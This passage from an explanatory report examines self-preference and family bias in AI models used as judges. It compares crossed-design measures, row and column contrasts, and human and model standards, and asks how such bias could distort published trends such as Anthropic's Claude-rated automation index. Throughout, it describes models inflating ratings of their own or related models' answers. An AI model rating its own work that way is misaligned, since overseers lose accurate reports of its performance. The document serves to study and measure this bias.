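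*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* describes two cases in which a model rated its own caption favorably despite factual errors. In a caption for a photograph, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not there. Most of the other models gave this caption a lower score than they usually gave, but Gemini gave it a perfect score. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, rated its own caption well above its average score although it had mistaken rice crispy balls for marshmallows. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the bias, so the cases don't show how often it happens.

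### An older model that favors its successors

The same study comes closest to direct evidence about successive models. Researchers at Keio University had 12 multimodal models (which can read images as well as text) each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions as a reference and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

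The Philautia-Eval method starts with a table of the average score each judge gave each generator. Some judges were much harsher than others. With reference captions, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Molmo gave 0.490. To put harsh and lenient judges on the same scale, the method subtracts each judge's average from its scores and divides the result by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

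They then did the same for each generator across the 12 judges, which removed differences in how good the captions were. A value of 1 in the final table means a judge rated a generator one standard deviation above the judges' average for it. The researchers call a model's value for its own captions its "philautia score", after the Greek word for self-love. All 12 philautia scores were above zero, both with and without references.

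LLaVA-1.5 also favored two later models from its family. Without references, its values for LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision were 1.40 and 1.30, both higher than most values for other models' captions. The researchers think inherited parts and data are the likely reason. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image reader to its language model. LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from image descriptions written by a version of LLaVA-NeXT. LLaVA-1.5 favored LLaVA-OneVision even though LLaVA-OneVision's language model came from the Qwen series and LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna.

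The invented example assumes that favor fades with distance, but these values do not fit that assumption. LLaVA-1.5's value for its own captions was 1.26, slightly lower than its values for its successors' captions. If LLaVA-1.5 gave all three models about the same bonus in points, its scores would show the family's trend correctly but overrate the whole family against outsiders. If it gave its successors a larger bonus, an old judge would exaggerate progress instead of hiding it.

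We can't tell from the published values which of these is true, because the method measures favor relative to how much the judges disagree about a generator. When most judges agree closely, a small difference in points can produce a high value. With 12 judges, the arithmetic also limits any value to a little over 3. InternVL2.5's philautia score of 3.02 with references is near that limit, so its own rating accounted for most of the disagreement about its captions, but it didn't necessarily add a large number of points.

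One unusual judge can also change another model's result. Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score with references was only 0.49, partly because LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions extremely low. Removing LLaVA-1.5 from the table raised the score to 0.93. Because the method compares judges with one another, it also can't detect a preference that most of them share.

The reference captions also had a large effect. Removing them lowered LLaVA-1.5's philautia score from 2.36 to 1.26 and raised GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 1.08. A developer that added reference answers halfway through a series might therefore change the bonus even if the judge stayed the same.

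The researchers compared the models at one time and did not study a trend. The three LLaVA models also differ in size as well as age (13 billion parameters for LLaVA-1.5 and 7 billion for the other two). The finding is evidence that an older model can favor its successors on a task that requires a single sentence. How much this would distort a chart of LLaVA's progress is unknown.

The team also built a panel of judges, called Pomms, to reduce the bias. They used a selection procedure to add judges one at a time and a simple statistical model to weight them so that the combined score would match human ratings. A panel of five, including GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision, had an overall philautia score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. The panel matched human rankings about as well as GPT-4o on one set of captions (a correlation of 56.4 for the panel and 56.1 for GPT-4o, where 100 is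 perfect agreement) and slightly worse on another (59.0 and 61.5).

However, a panel that is less biased on average can still distort a trend. The panel's values for LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision were −0.18, 0.14 and −0.90. It was close to neutral on the two older models but seems to have underrated LLaVA-OneVision, even though that model was one of its five members. An evaluator who used this panel to follow the LLaVA family might underestimate the progress from LLaVA-NeXT to LLaVA-OneVision.

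### Trends that Claude models rate

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Anthropic's post about the index, the company used its own models to make the ratings, so the trend depends on related raters, though they don't choose between answers.

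The index uses a six-level automation scale from the research organization Epoch AI. At AL0 AI is not involved, and at AL5 it works without a person in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based its ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages.

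An autonomy rating measures who did the work and how closely a person directed it, so poor work could still get a high rating. A judge's preference for familiar wording would not obviously raise that rating. The self-preference studies described so far tested judgments of quality, so their results can't be used to estimate bias in the index.

A Claude rater may also accept another Claude model's account of its own work too readily. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, so Claude may have written some of the records. Written records may also leave out directions that a person gave in conversation, which would make Claude look more independent. The rater might instead undercount Claude's share, for instance when a person posts the results of work that Claude did. No one seems to have published a measurement of error in either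 direction.

The index also differs from an average score because it measures the share of work above a threshold, so even a constant leniency may not cancel out when months are compared. Suppose a rater always puts borderline work at AL4 when it belongs at AL3. If 1% of the work is borderline in the first month and 10% in the last, this leniency adds 1 percentage point to the index in the first month and 10 in the last. The share of borderline work could plausibly grow as a model improves, since more tasks come close to the threshold before they cross it.

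In Anthropic's figures, the raters put less than 1% of the work at AL4 in February, so they can't have overcounted by more than that amount then. They could have overcounted by much more in August, so the exact figure of 26% deserves less confidence. Still, the rise is too large to blame on a small bias, and it seems likely that Claude's role did grow.

Some outside evidence bears on the broader claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. The researchers also disagreed among themselves, and Anthropic's redactions limited the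 detail they could publish. This evidence supports the direction of the index but does not test its ratings. A direct test would have people, or outside models, rate a sample of the same records from February and August without knowing which month each record came from.

Another Anthropic series, the Economic Index, tracks how people use Claude. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) notes that Claude classifies this use by answering a fixed set of questions. The share of "automation", in which users hand over a task instead of working through it with Claude, was 41% in January 2025, 42% in March, 49% in August and 45% in November. These changes are fairly small, and any of them could arise if the rater became slightly more likely to classify a conversation as automation. The comparison is safest if the same version of Claude classified all four samples using the same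 questions.

The Economic Index also estimates how often Claude succeeds, which is closer to judging answers. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that Claude succeeds at most of its tasks, but less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Outside tests of long tasks show a similar pattern, which makes the direction of this decline believable. But if a Claude rater misses more errors on harder tasks, the real decline is steeper than reported.

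Some of the trends Anthropic cites depend much less on a judge's opinion. Anthropic notes that AI systems went from about 20% success on CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. In that benchmark, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data, so the standard comes from the paper rather than from a related model.

### The missing measurement

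No study seems to have measured how far a related judge distorted a published trend, although a recent or little-known one could exist. Such a study could have outside judges rescore the answers from a developer's published series and compare the two slopes. The existing evidence is indirect and combines studies of the bias itself with arithmetic about its effect on a trend.

The statistical tools for this already exist. Ansari and colleagues kept each answer fixed and compared the rank its own model gave it with the average rank from outside judges. They also tested whether self-preference changed across four length conditions, with a null hypothesis of no change. The same test with model generations in place of lengths would show whether the bonus cancels. It would require the original answers from every generation, and outside researchers can't recreate answers from models the developer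 has withdrawn.

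## Measuring the bias by having every judge rate every model

An evaluator has to measure a judge's bonus before checking whether it changes between generations. Counting how often a judge prefers its own answer mixes bias with quality. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's in 99.4% of comparisons, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 18.8%. Claude looks far more biased than Qwen by this count, but some of the gap may come from differences in the quality of their answers.

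The study's published ranks imply that the seven other judges placed Claude's answers above a rival's about 86% of the time, and Qwen's only about 14% of the time. Claude favored itself by roughly 14 percentage points and Qwen by roughly 5, but most of the difference between their win rates came from the whole panel's opinion of their answers.

### The crossed design

That comparison is possible only because every judge in the study rated every generator's answers, which is called a crossed design. The results fit in a table with a row for each judge and a column for each generator, so a row shows how one judge rated different models' answers and a column shows how different judges rated the same answers. If judges and generators are listed in the same order, the related pairs lie on the diagonal.

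*Who Judges Matters* applies this design to four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The researchers collected answers to 194 prompts from MT-Bench and two similar sets. Four families make six pairs, and a judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so any favor it showed its own family's answers was family preference rather than self-preference.

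A family earned 1 point of support for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, averaged over the two orders. The researchers then averaged the support across the 582 comparisons in each of the table's 16 cells.

### Separating quality from family preference

The study treats the support that a judge gives a generator as a sum:

support = overall average + judge term + generator term (b) + interaction term (γ)

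The judge term is how much support a judge gives overall. Here, each comparison is worth exactly one point, so every judge's average support is 0.5 and the judge term is zero. The generator term, b, is how much better or worse than average a family does across all judges. The interaction term, γ, is the extra support that a particular judge gives a particular family beyond these two terms. By definition, the b terms of the four families add up to zero, and the γ terms add up to zero along each row and column.

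Suppose an evaluator tries to measure a judge's bias by reading along its row, comparing its support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Since the four b terms add up to zero, those of the other three families average −b/3. The judge's γ terms for those families average −γ/3 for the same reason. So the difference is:

row contrast = (b + γ) − (−b/3 − γ/3) = 4/3 × (b + γ)

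The result still includes b, the quality of the family's answers, so a judge looks more biased than it is when its family is strong and less biased than it is when its family is weak.

The correction is to read down the column instead, comparing the support a family gets from its own judge with the average it gets from the other three. All four judges are rating the same answers, so b is the same for each and cancels:

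column contrast = (b + γ) − (b − γ/3) = 4/3 × γ

The factor of 4/3 appears because the related judge is one of the four judges whose γ terms must add up to zero. With n families, the factor would be n/(n − 1).

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Column contrast | Row contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |
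| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.00 |

Qwen's column contrast is 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076, and Yi's is 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076, so their judges favored their own families equally. Their row contrasts differ only because Qwen had the strongest answers in the study and Yi the weakest. Each row adds up to 2, so Qwen's judge gave the other families an average of (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460, for a row contrast of 0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160. The same calculation for Yi gives −0.004.

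Across the four families, the row contrast had a correlation of 0.95 with ability, which the researchers estimated with a Bradley–Terry model (a standard way of turning wins and losses into a strength rating). The column contrast had a correlation of −0.24 with ability. Four families are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the algebra shows why the first is so high.

### Family preference in four open models

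All four column contrasts were positive. Their average, which the study calls the global lift, was 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084), so on average a family got about 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Averaging the row contrasts would have given the same figure, because the b terms cancel across families. The error matters when an evaluator wants to know which judge is biased.

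For scale, 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in a recent AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten. The 6.7 points and the leaderboard gaps measure different things, so this comparison does not show that the leaderboard's order is wrong.

The researchers also tested whether differences in quality could explain the lift. Two human raters compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. When the researchers added these shared verdicts to a statistical model of the AI judges' choices, the estimated effect of family barely changed, going from 0.370 to 0.382 on a log-odds scale.

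This result offers limited reassurance because all four judges rated each of these pairs. Related and outside judges saw the same answers, so a control for quality had almost nothing to remove. The check also doesn't show whether the related judge or the outside judges were closer to the truth. The panel as a whole matched the human verdicts only 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common verdict.

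Part of the lift may come from familiarity, the tendency to favor predictable text. On average, judges assigned tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other families' answers. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

These results don't establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this kind of model, adding a variable can change the other coefficients just by rescaling them. A third factor, such as a shared idea of what a good answer contains, might also make a text both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. The researchers measured predictability only over the first 400 characters of each answer. Testing for cause would require varying how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

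The researchers varied the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges in 72 combinations. The estimated lift was positive in all of them, but ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. Much of the effect came from Qwen's judge, and removing it lowered the global lift to 0.037. When smaller judges repeated part of the test without the compression used in the main run, the global lift was 0.066, but the separate results for Qwen and Llama were no longer clearly above zero.

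### When the order of the answers decides the verdict

The judges in this study named a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

Random mistakes can't explain why a judge would pick different winners in the two orders more than 50% of the time. If a judge chooses its preferred answer with probability p regardless of the order, it picks different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 50% when p is 0.5. Gemma and Yi exceeded that limit, so the order itself must have influenced them.

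A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q would pick a different winner when the two answers swap places with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate fits a q of about 0.88. The rates for Llama and Qwen are below 50%, so they could reflect either random mistakes or a milder preference for the first answer.

The researchers counted a reversed pair as a tie. This stops a preference for the first answer from looking like family preference, but it also discards any family preference in that pair. Gemma had the largest lift of the four even though nearly four-fifths of its pairs became ties.

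Among pairs where the judge chose the same winner both times, the lift was 0.211, about three times the main figure. This suggests that a judge's inconsistency can hide how strongly it favors its own model family. The higher figure isn't a corrected estimate, though, because consistent pairs differ from the rest and a disproportionate number came from Qwen's judge.

### Eight current models judging medical answers

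*Who Judges Matters* covers only older, open models that never judged themselves. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues tested eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model answered 620 questions that practicing US physicians had asked about patient care. Each then judged all eight answers to every question, including its own. It scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them. The judges saw the answers in random order and without model names.

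Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is a column contrast that uses ranks instead of support:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model's own judge

If outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. The team calculated this for every answer and averaged over the questions.

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias (places) | Answer Score Bias (points out of 5) | Own-Answer Win Rate |
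|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places and a range of 0.32 to 2.94. Moving up one place means beating one more of the seven rivals, so 1.22 places is equivalent to winning about 17 percentage points more comparisons. This is well above the 6.7 points in *Who Judges Matters*, but the two studies used different models and questions, and only the medical study includes judges rating their own answers.

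### Three measures that disagree

The other two columns of the table would lead to different conclusions about the same judges. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than outside judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower. This is probably because it scores every model harshly, which lowers the scores it gives without changing how it ranks the answers.

The win rate can hide self-preference, as it does for the Qwen models. Qwen 3.5 122B beat only 30.2% of its rivals in its own rankings, but it still ranked its own answers 0.73 places higher than outside judges did.

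Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate but almost no score bias, and its rank bias was only the fourth largest. Outside judges already gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its own judge could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. A stronger preference would hardly have shown, so its rank bias can't fairly be compared with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers started at a lower rank and had more room to rise.

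### Names, rubrics and siblings

Ansari and colleagues repeated parts of the test with the same answers under other conditions. On 200 questions, they showed the judges which model had written each answer. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so seeing the names did not make the judges favor themselves more.

The judges also ranked the answers to 100 questions without the five criteria. The average bias was 1.26 places, about the same as before, and seven of the eight judges still clearly favored themselves. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the smallest bias in the main test. The criteria did affect the exact order of the answers. When they were removed, the judges kept the same preference between two answers 91.5% of the time but the same full ranking only 16.1% of the time.

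The team also looked for family preference. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's rating of its own answers, and Ansari and colleagues caution that it can't separate family preference from self-preference.

The published averages still allow a rough estimate if the family figure gives equal weight to the model that wrote the answer and to its sibling. If siblings had shown no favor, including them would have cut the effect to about 0.6 places. Instead, the family figure is 1.27 and the self-preference figure is 1.22, which implies that models ranked their siblings' answers about 1.2 places higher than judges from other families did, and their own about 1.4 places higher. This suggests strong family preference, but confirming it and checking whether it holds in all four families would require the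 rankings each sibling gave.

The study's largest gap is that it has no human standard, because a blinded review by physicians was still incomplete when the paper appeared. Without that review, we can't tell how often a model was right to rank its own answer higher than the other judges did. Each model also answered each question only once, and each judge ranked the answers only once, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

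### What comparing judges cannot reveal

A column contrast treats the outside judges as a neutral standard, but they have their own answers in the same list and promote those too. Suppose all eight judges agree on the true order, except that each moves its own answer up d places. The d answers that it passes each drop by one place, so its seven rivals lose d places in total, or d/7 each on average. Averaged over all eight models, an answer is therefore d places too high with its own judge and d/7 too low with the others:

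Answer Rank Bias = d + d/7 = 8d/7

The same n/(n − 1) factor applies here, with eight models instead of four, so an average measured bias of 1.22 places means that judges moved their own answers up by about 1.07 places. The inflation is small but varies between models. A fair judge among seven biased ones would typically appear to favor itself by about 0.15 places, because the others push its answers down when they move their own up. This effect disappears for a model that always comes last, because the other models already rank above it.

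A bias that all the judges share is a bigger problem because comparing the judges doesn't reveal it. If every judge placed Claude's answers one place too high, the rank Claude gave itself and the average rank the other judges gave it would shift together, and the difference between them would stay the same. The generator term, b, would include the shared error, which would look like quality. Answer length is one plausible source of shared bias. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and we can't tell from the judges' rankings whether the extra length made it more useful.

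### Weaker and mixed results

Smaller tests have found less bias, or none. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had three large models compare feedback that smaller models gave on stories. With the same column contrast, they found that the Gemma judge favored its family by 3.8 percentage points and the Llama judge by 2.6, while the Qwen judge rated its family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. *Who Judges Matters* covered the same three series, and Qwen's contrast there was +7.6 points, so bias measured on one task may not carry over to another.

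The table also shows a bigger disagreement unrelated to shared families. The Gemma judge rated Llama 5.1 points lower than the other two judges did. When ordinary differences between judges are this large, a contrast of 2 or 3 points from three judges is weak evidence for or against family bias.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that allow a crossed comparison of just two models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each tried to work out what 84 small neural networks did, and each then judged both sets of descriptions against a reference. GPT accepted 73% of its own descriptions and 85% of Gemini's, a 12-point advantage for Gemini. Gemini accepted 67% of GPT's and 90% of its own, a 23-point advantage for Gemini. Subtracting the first advantage from the second cancels differences in description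 quality and judge severity, and leaves 11 points in the direction of self-preference.

That figure depends on only about nine verdicts, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The same calculation for descriptions of the networks' individual parts gives −3 points, slightly against self-preference. Khan and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. Their judges had a reference to check against, which probably made their verdicts depend less on preference.

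Bias may also be smaller when a judge describes answers instead of choosing the better one. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 decide which of two answers showed more of a given trait, such as politeness or humor. They covered 40 traits in ten models, always comparing with GPT-4o. To look for family bias, they took the gap between the two judges' ratings of a family and subtracted the same gap for GPT models, which were related to neither judge. Averaged over all traits, the result was only 0.02 in the direction of each judge's family, on a scale from −1 to 1. For some traits it was 0.2 or more, but in both directions. The team concluded that the effect was too small to change their main findings.

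Other recent papers disagree about whether the bias exists. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* compares the scores that ten judges gave to their own and others' outputs. The raw differences ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a Qwen model. These are row contrasts, so they reflect differences in output quality as well as any bias. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

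*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable preference for any of three families, with estimates between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, whereas *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports a positive bias for most related pairs in a multilingual test. Both papers subtract human ratings from each judge's ratings, then subtract the same difference for outside judges. If the humans and all the judges rated the same answers, the human ratings cancel in the second step. Both measures then reduce to a column contrast, the difference between related and outside judges' ratings of the same model, which cannot detect errors that all the judges make.

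### Adding model generations

To study a trend, an evaluator can give each generation of a family its own column in the table. The lift for a generation is the related judge's score minus the average score from the outside judges, and the evaluator then checks whether it changes from one generation to the next:

change in lift = related judge's measured gain − outside judges' measured gain

The invented family from the previous section shows how this works when its newest member is the judge.

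| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related judge | 60 | 65 | 71 |
| Average of outside judges | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| Lift | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The lift grows by 3 points, so the related judge overstates the family's total progress by 3 points. As before, severity cancels out if the same judges score every generation. If the lift were constant, the related judge and the outside judges would measure the same progress.

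Findeis and colleagues published ratings that show how far two judges can differ on such a series. Their Gemini judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as much more polite than GPT-4o (+0.47) but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, as less polite than GPT-4o (−0.18), a fall of 0.65. The Claude judge rated both Gemini models as less polite than GPT-4o (−0.22 and −0.42), a fall of only 0.20. Both judges found a decline, but the Gemini judge's was more than three times as steep. This is an extreme case, because politeness produced the largest disagreement of the 40 traits for Gemini models. With only two judges, we can't tell which slope is right.

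An apparent change in lift might also be due to chance. Since every generation answers the same questions, the evaluator can calculate the change for each question, average these changes, and put a confidence interval around the average. With three or more generations, a single joint test is safer than a separate test for each pair, because each extra test increases the chance of a false positive.

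Ansari and colleagues used such a joint test, Hotelling's T², on 1,600 simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. They showed the judges the first two, four, six or eight turns and found average biases of 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 places, respectively. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The quality of the conversations, however, changed a lot. Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first of the eight models at two turns to last at eight, and its win rate in its own rankings fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its rank bias stayed positive throughout, as expected if the measure separates bias from quality.

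However, the average bias can stay steady while individual judges change. Between two turns and eight, Claude Opus 5's bias rose from 0.10 to 0.47 places while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 1.05 to 0.65, so someone who relies on one judge for a series needs to test that judge. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the lift is constant. The confidence interval shows how large a change is consistent with the data, and the evaluator can compare that with the progress they hope to detect.

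In a long series, adding a new model can push every older answer down a place in the ranking, so the judges have to rank all the generations together again. Ranks also have a ceiling, as the case of Claude Opus 5 showed. If outside judges move a family from fourth place to second, its own judge can raise it by at most one place instead of three. Pairwise comparisons with rivals of similar quality leave more room to detect a judge's preference for its own family.

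## Separating bias from real differences in quality

A crossed design measures how much a related judge and an outside judge disagree about an answer, but it can't show which judge is closer to the truth. An evaluator needs an outside standard, such as human ratings or an answer key, to determine that.

*Beyond the Surface* had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answer the same open-ended requests, and each model then judged the pairs of answers. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The column contrast is therefore 2.3 percentage points, which suggests that Qwen favored itself. But a panel of three other models, used as the standard, gave Qwen's answers 54.5%. Measured against that standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. The column contrast combined these two errors, which made Qwen look biased toward its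 own answers.

Researchers have used at least five kinds of outside standard, and some later methods show that earlier ones measured something other than self-preference.

### Human ratings in a regression

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared how a judge rates its own answers with how it rates other models' answers that people consider equally good. Their regression has this form:

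judge's rating = judge's leniency + β × human rating + γ (own answer) + λ (relative's answer) + criterion effect + error

The slope β measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the human ones. γ estimates how much the judge adds to its ratings of its own answers (self-preference), and λ estimates how much it adds to its ratings of answers from other models in its family (family preference). The criterion effect allows for differences between criteria such as helpfulness and conciseness.

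In the team's illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate the judge's answer and a rival's at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the rival's 0.40. If people rate the judge's answer at 0.3 and the rival's at 0.6, the judge gives its own answer 0.49 and the rival's 0.48. These nearly equal scores make the judge look impartial, although its bias hasn't changed.

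This method compares scores within a judge's row and uses human ratings to remove differences in quality, so its errors differ from those of a column contrast. If every AI judge favors long answers more than people do, a column contrast does not detect this shared bias, while the regression counts it as self-preference in any judge that writes long answers. When the researchers added answer length to the regression, their estimates barely changed.

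Nine models each answered 596 requests and then rated all 5,364 answers in November 2024. Three trained people also rated every answer on six criteria. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. Llama 3 8B underrated its own, mainly because it judged their faithfulness to the source text too harshly. Claude and GPT judges also favored answers from related models, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are weak evidence of which current judges are biased.

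The differences between Claude models matter more when measuring a trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored itself, but the older Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did. If each of these models had judged itself, the increase in self-preference would have exaggerated Claude's progress. Self-preference probably doesn't grow steadily, though, because the still older Claude 1.3 also favored itself in a separate dataset with ratings from crowdworkers.

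Both the biases and the differences between models were small. Most average ratings fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about 0.02, similar in size to the self-preference.

The method assumes that human ratings measure quality well enough to control for it. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but much of that agreement came from the high marks that most answers received. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. When ratings are this noisy, the regression can count some real differences in quality as bias. That error would make strong judges seem to favor themselves and weak ones seem to underrate themselves, which is partly what the team found. But it doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored the weaker Claude 2.

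Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose correcting the judge's ratings by subtracting the estimated γ and λ. In a long series of model generations, an evaluator would have to re-estimate both for each new generation, using human ratings of its answers. Otherwise, the correction would assume that the bonus had stayed constant, when it may have changed.

### Gold judgments from other models

*Beyond the Surface* replaces the human raters with a panel of models, whose majority verdict it calls the gold judgment. Its measure is the DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge):

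DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold panel gives them

The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The method assumes that the judges' biases are small or offset one another, and that none of the three judges is related to the models under test. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the panel gave the larger model a 66% win rate and human annotators gave it 63%. The panel and the annotators agreed on only 74% of pairs, so the panel is more trustworthy for averages than for judging individual pairs.

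The researchers used the score to test two possible remedies. They first had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, and removed that model from the gold panel for this test. Rewriting reduced the bias of three models but did not remove it. With an "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and that of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 3.3% to 1.4%. A humorous style lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B's chat version from 8.4% to 5.9%.

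They also trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1% and 1.1%, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the chat versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately. This remedy is less useful than it looks, because the shared training data probably made the two models' answers more alike, so each judge had less reason to prefer its own. Sharing data also makes the models related, so they would be poor outside judges for each other.

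A judge can have a high DBG score without preferring its own answers. The smallest judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had a DBG score of 41.7% against Llama-3.1-70B. Suppose the gold panel gives a very weak model a win rate of 8%. If that model picks winners at random when it judges, it gives itself a win rate of 50%, so its DBG score is 42%.

A DBG score near zero can also be misleading. For example, a judge's own answers might be better in 90 of 100 comparisons. If the judge chooses its own answer in 82 of those 90, and in 8 of the 10 where its answer is worse, it chooses itself 90 times in total. That matches the number of comparisons it should win, so its DBG score is zero, even though it chose its own answer in 80% of the comparisons it should have lost.

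### Deserved and harmful self-preference

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated bias from real differences in quality by using tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma series compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, so differences between judges couldn't come from having different opponents.

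To tell deserved from harmful votes, the team considered only questions that either the judge or its opponent had answered correctly, but not both. They then calculated two rates and averaged each over the opponents:

deserved share = votes for own correct answers / all votes for own answers

harmful rate = votes for own wrong answers / questions the judge got wrong and its opponent got right

The two rates have different denominators, so both can be high. The imaginary judge above has a deserved share of 82/90, or 91%, and a harmful rate of 8/10, or 80%. Qwen2.5-72B also had high rates for both on the mathematics problems. When it chose its own answer, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time.

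By definition, harmful votes can occur only on questions that the judge got wrong, which are also the questions it is likely to judge worst. A judge that misunderstands a problem evaluates both answers with the same misunderstanding, so it can mistake the correct answer for a wrong one.

Better models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they tended to favor their own answers more often, especially in mathematics and on the multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Selection may also contribute, because a strong model solves the problems it would otherwise have answered with low confidence, so its remaining errors are those it makes with high confidence.

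A newer judge can be more likely to choose its own answer when that answer is worse, yet give itself fewer undeserved wins overall. Suppose an old judge's answer is worse in 30 of 100 comparisons, and it wrongly chooses itself in half of those. It gives itself 15 undeserved wins. If a newer judge's answer is worse in only 10 comparisons but it chooses itself in 80% of them, it gives itself 8. Someone studying a trend needs both the rate of wrong self-choices and the total.

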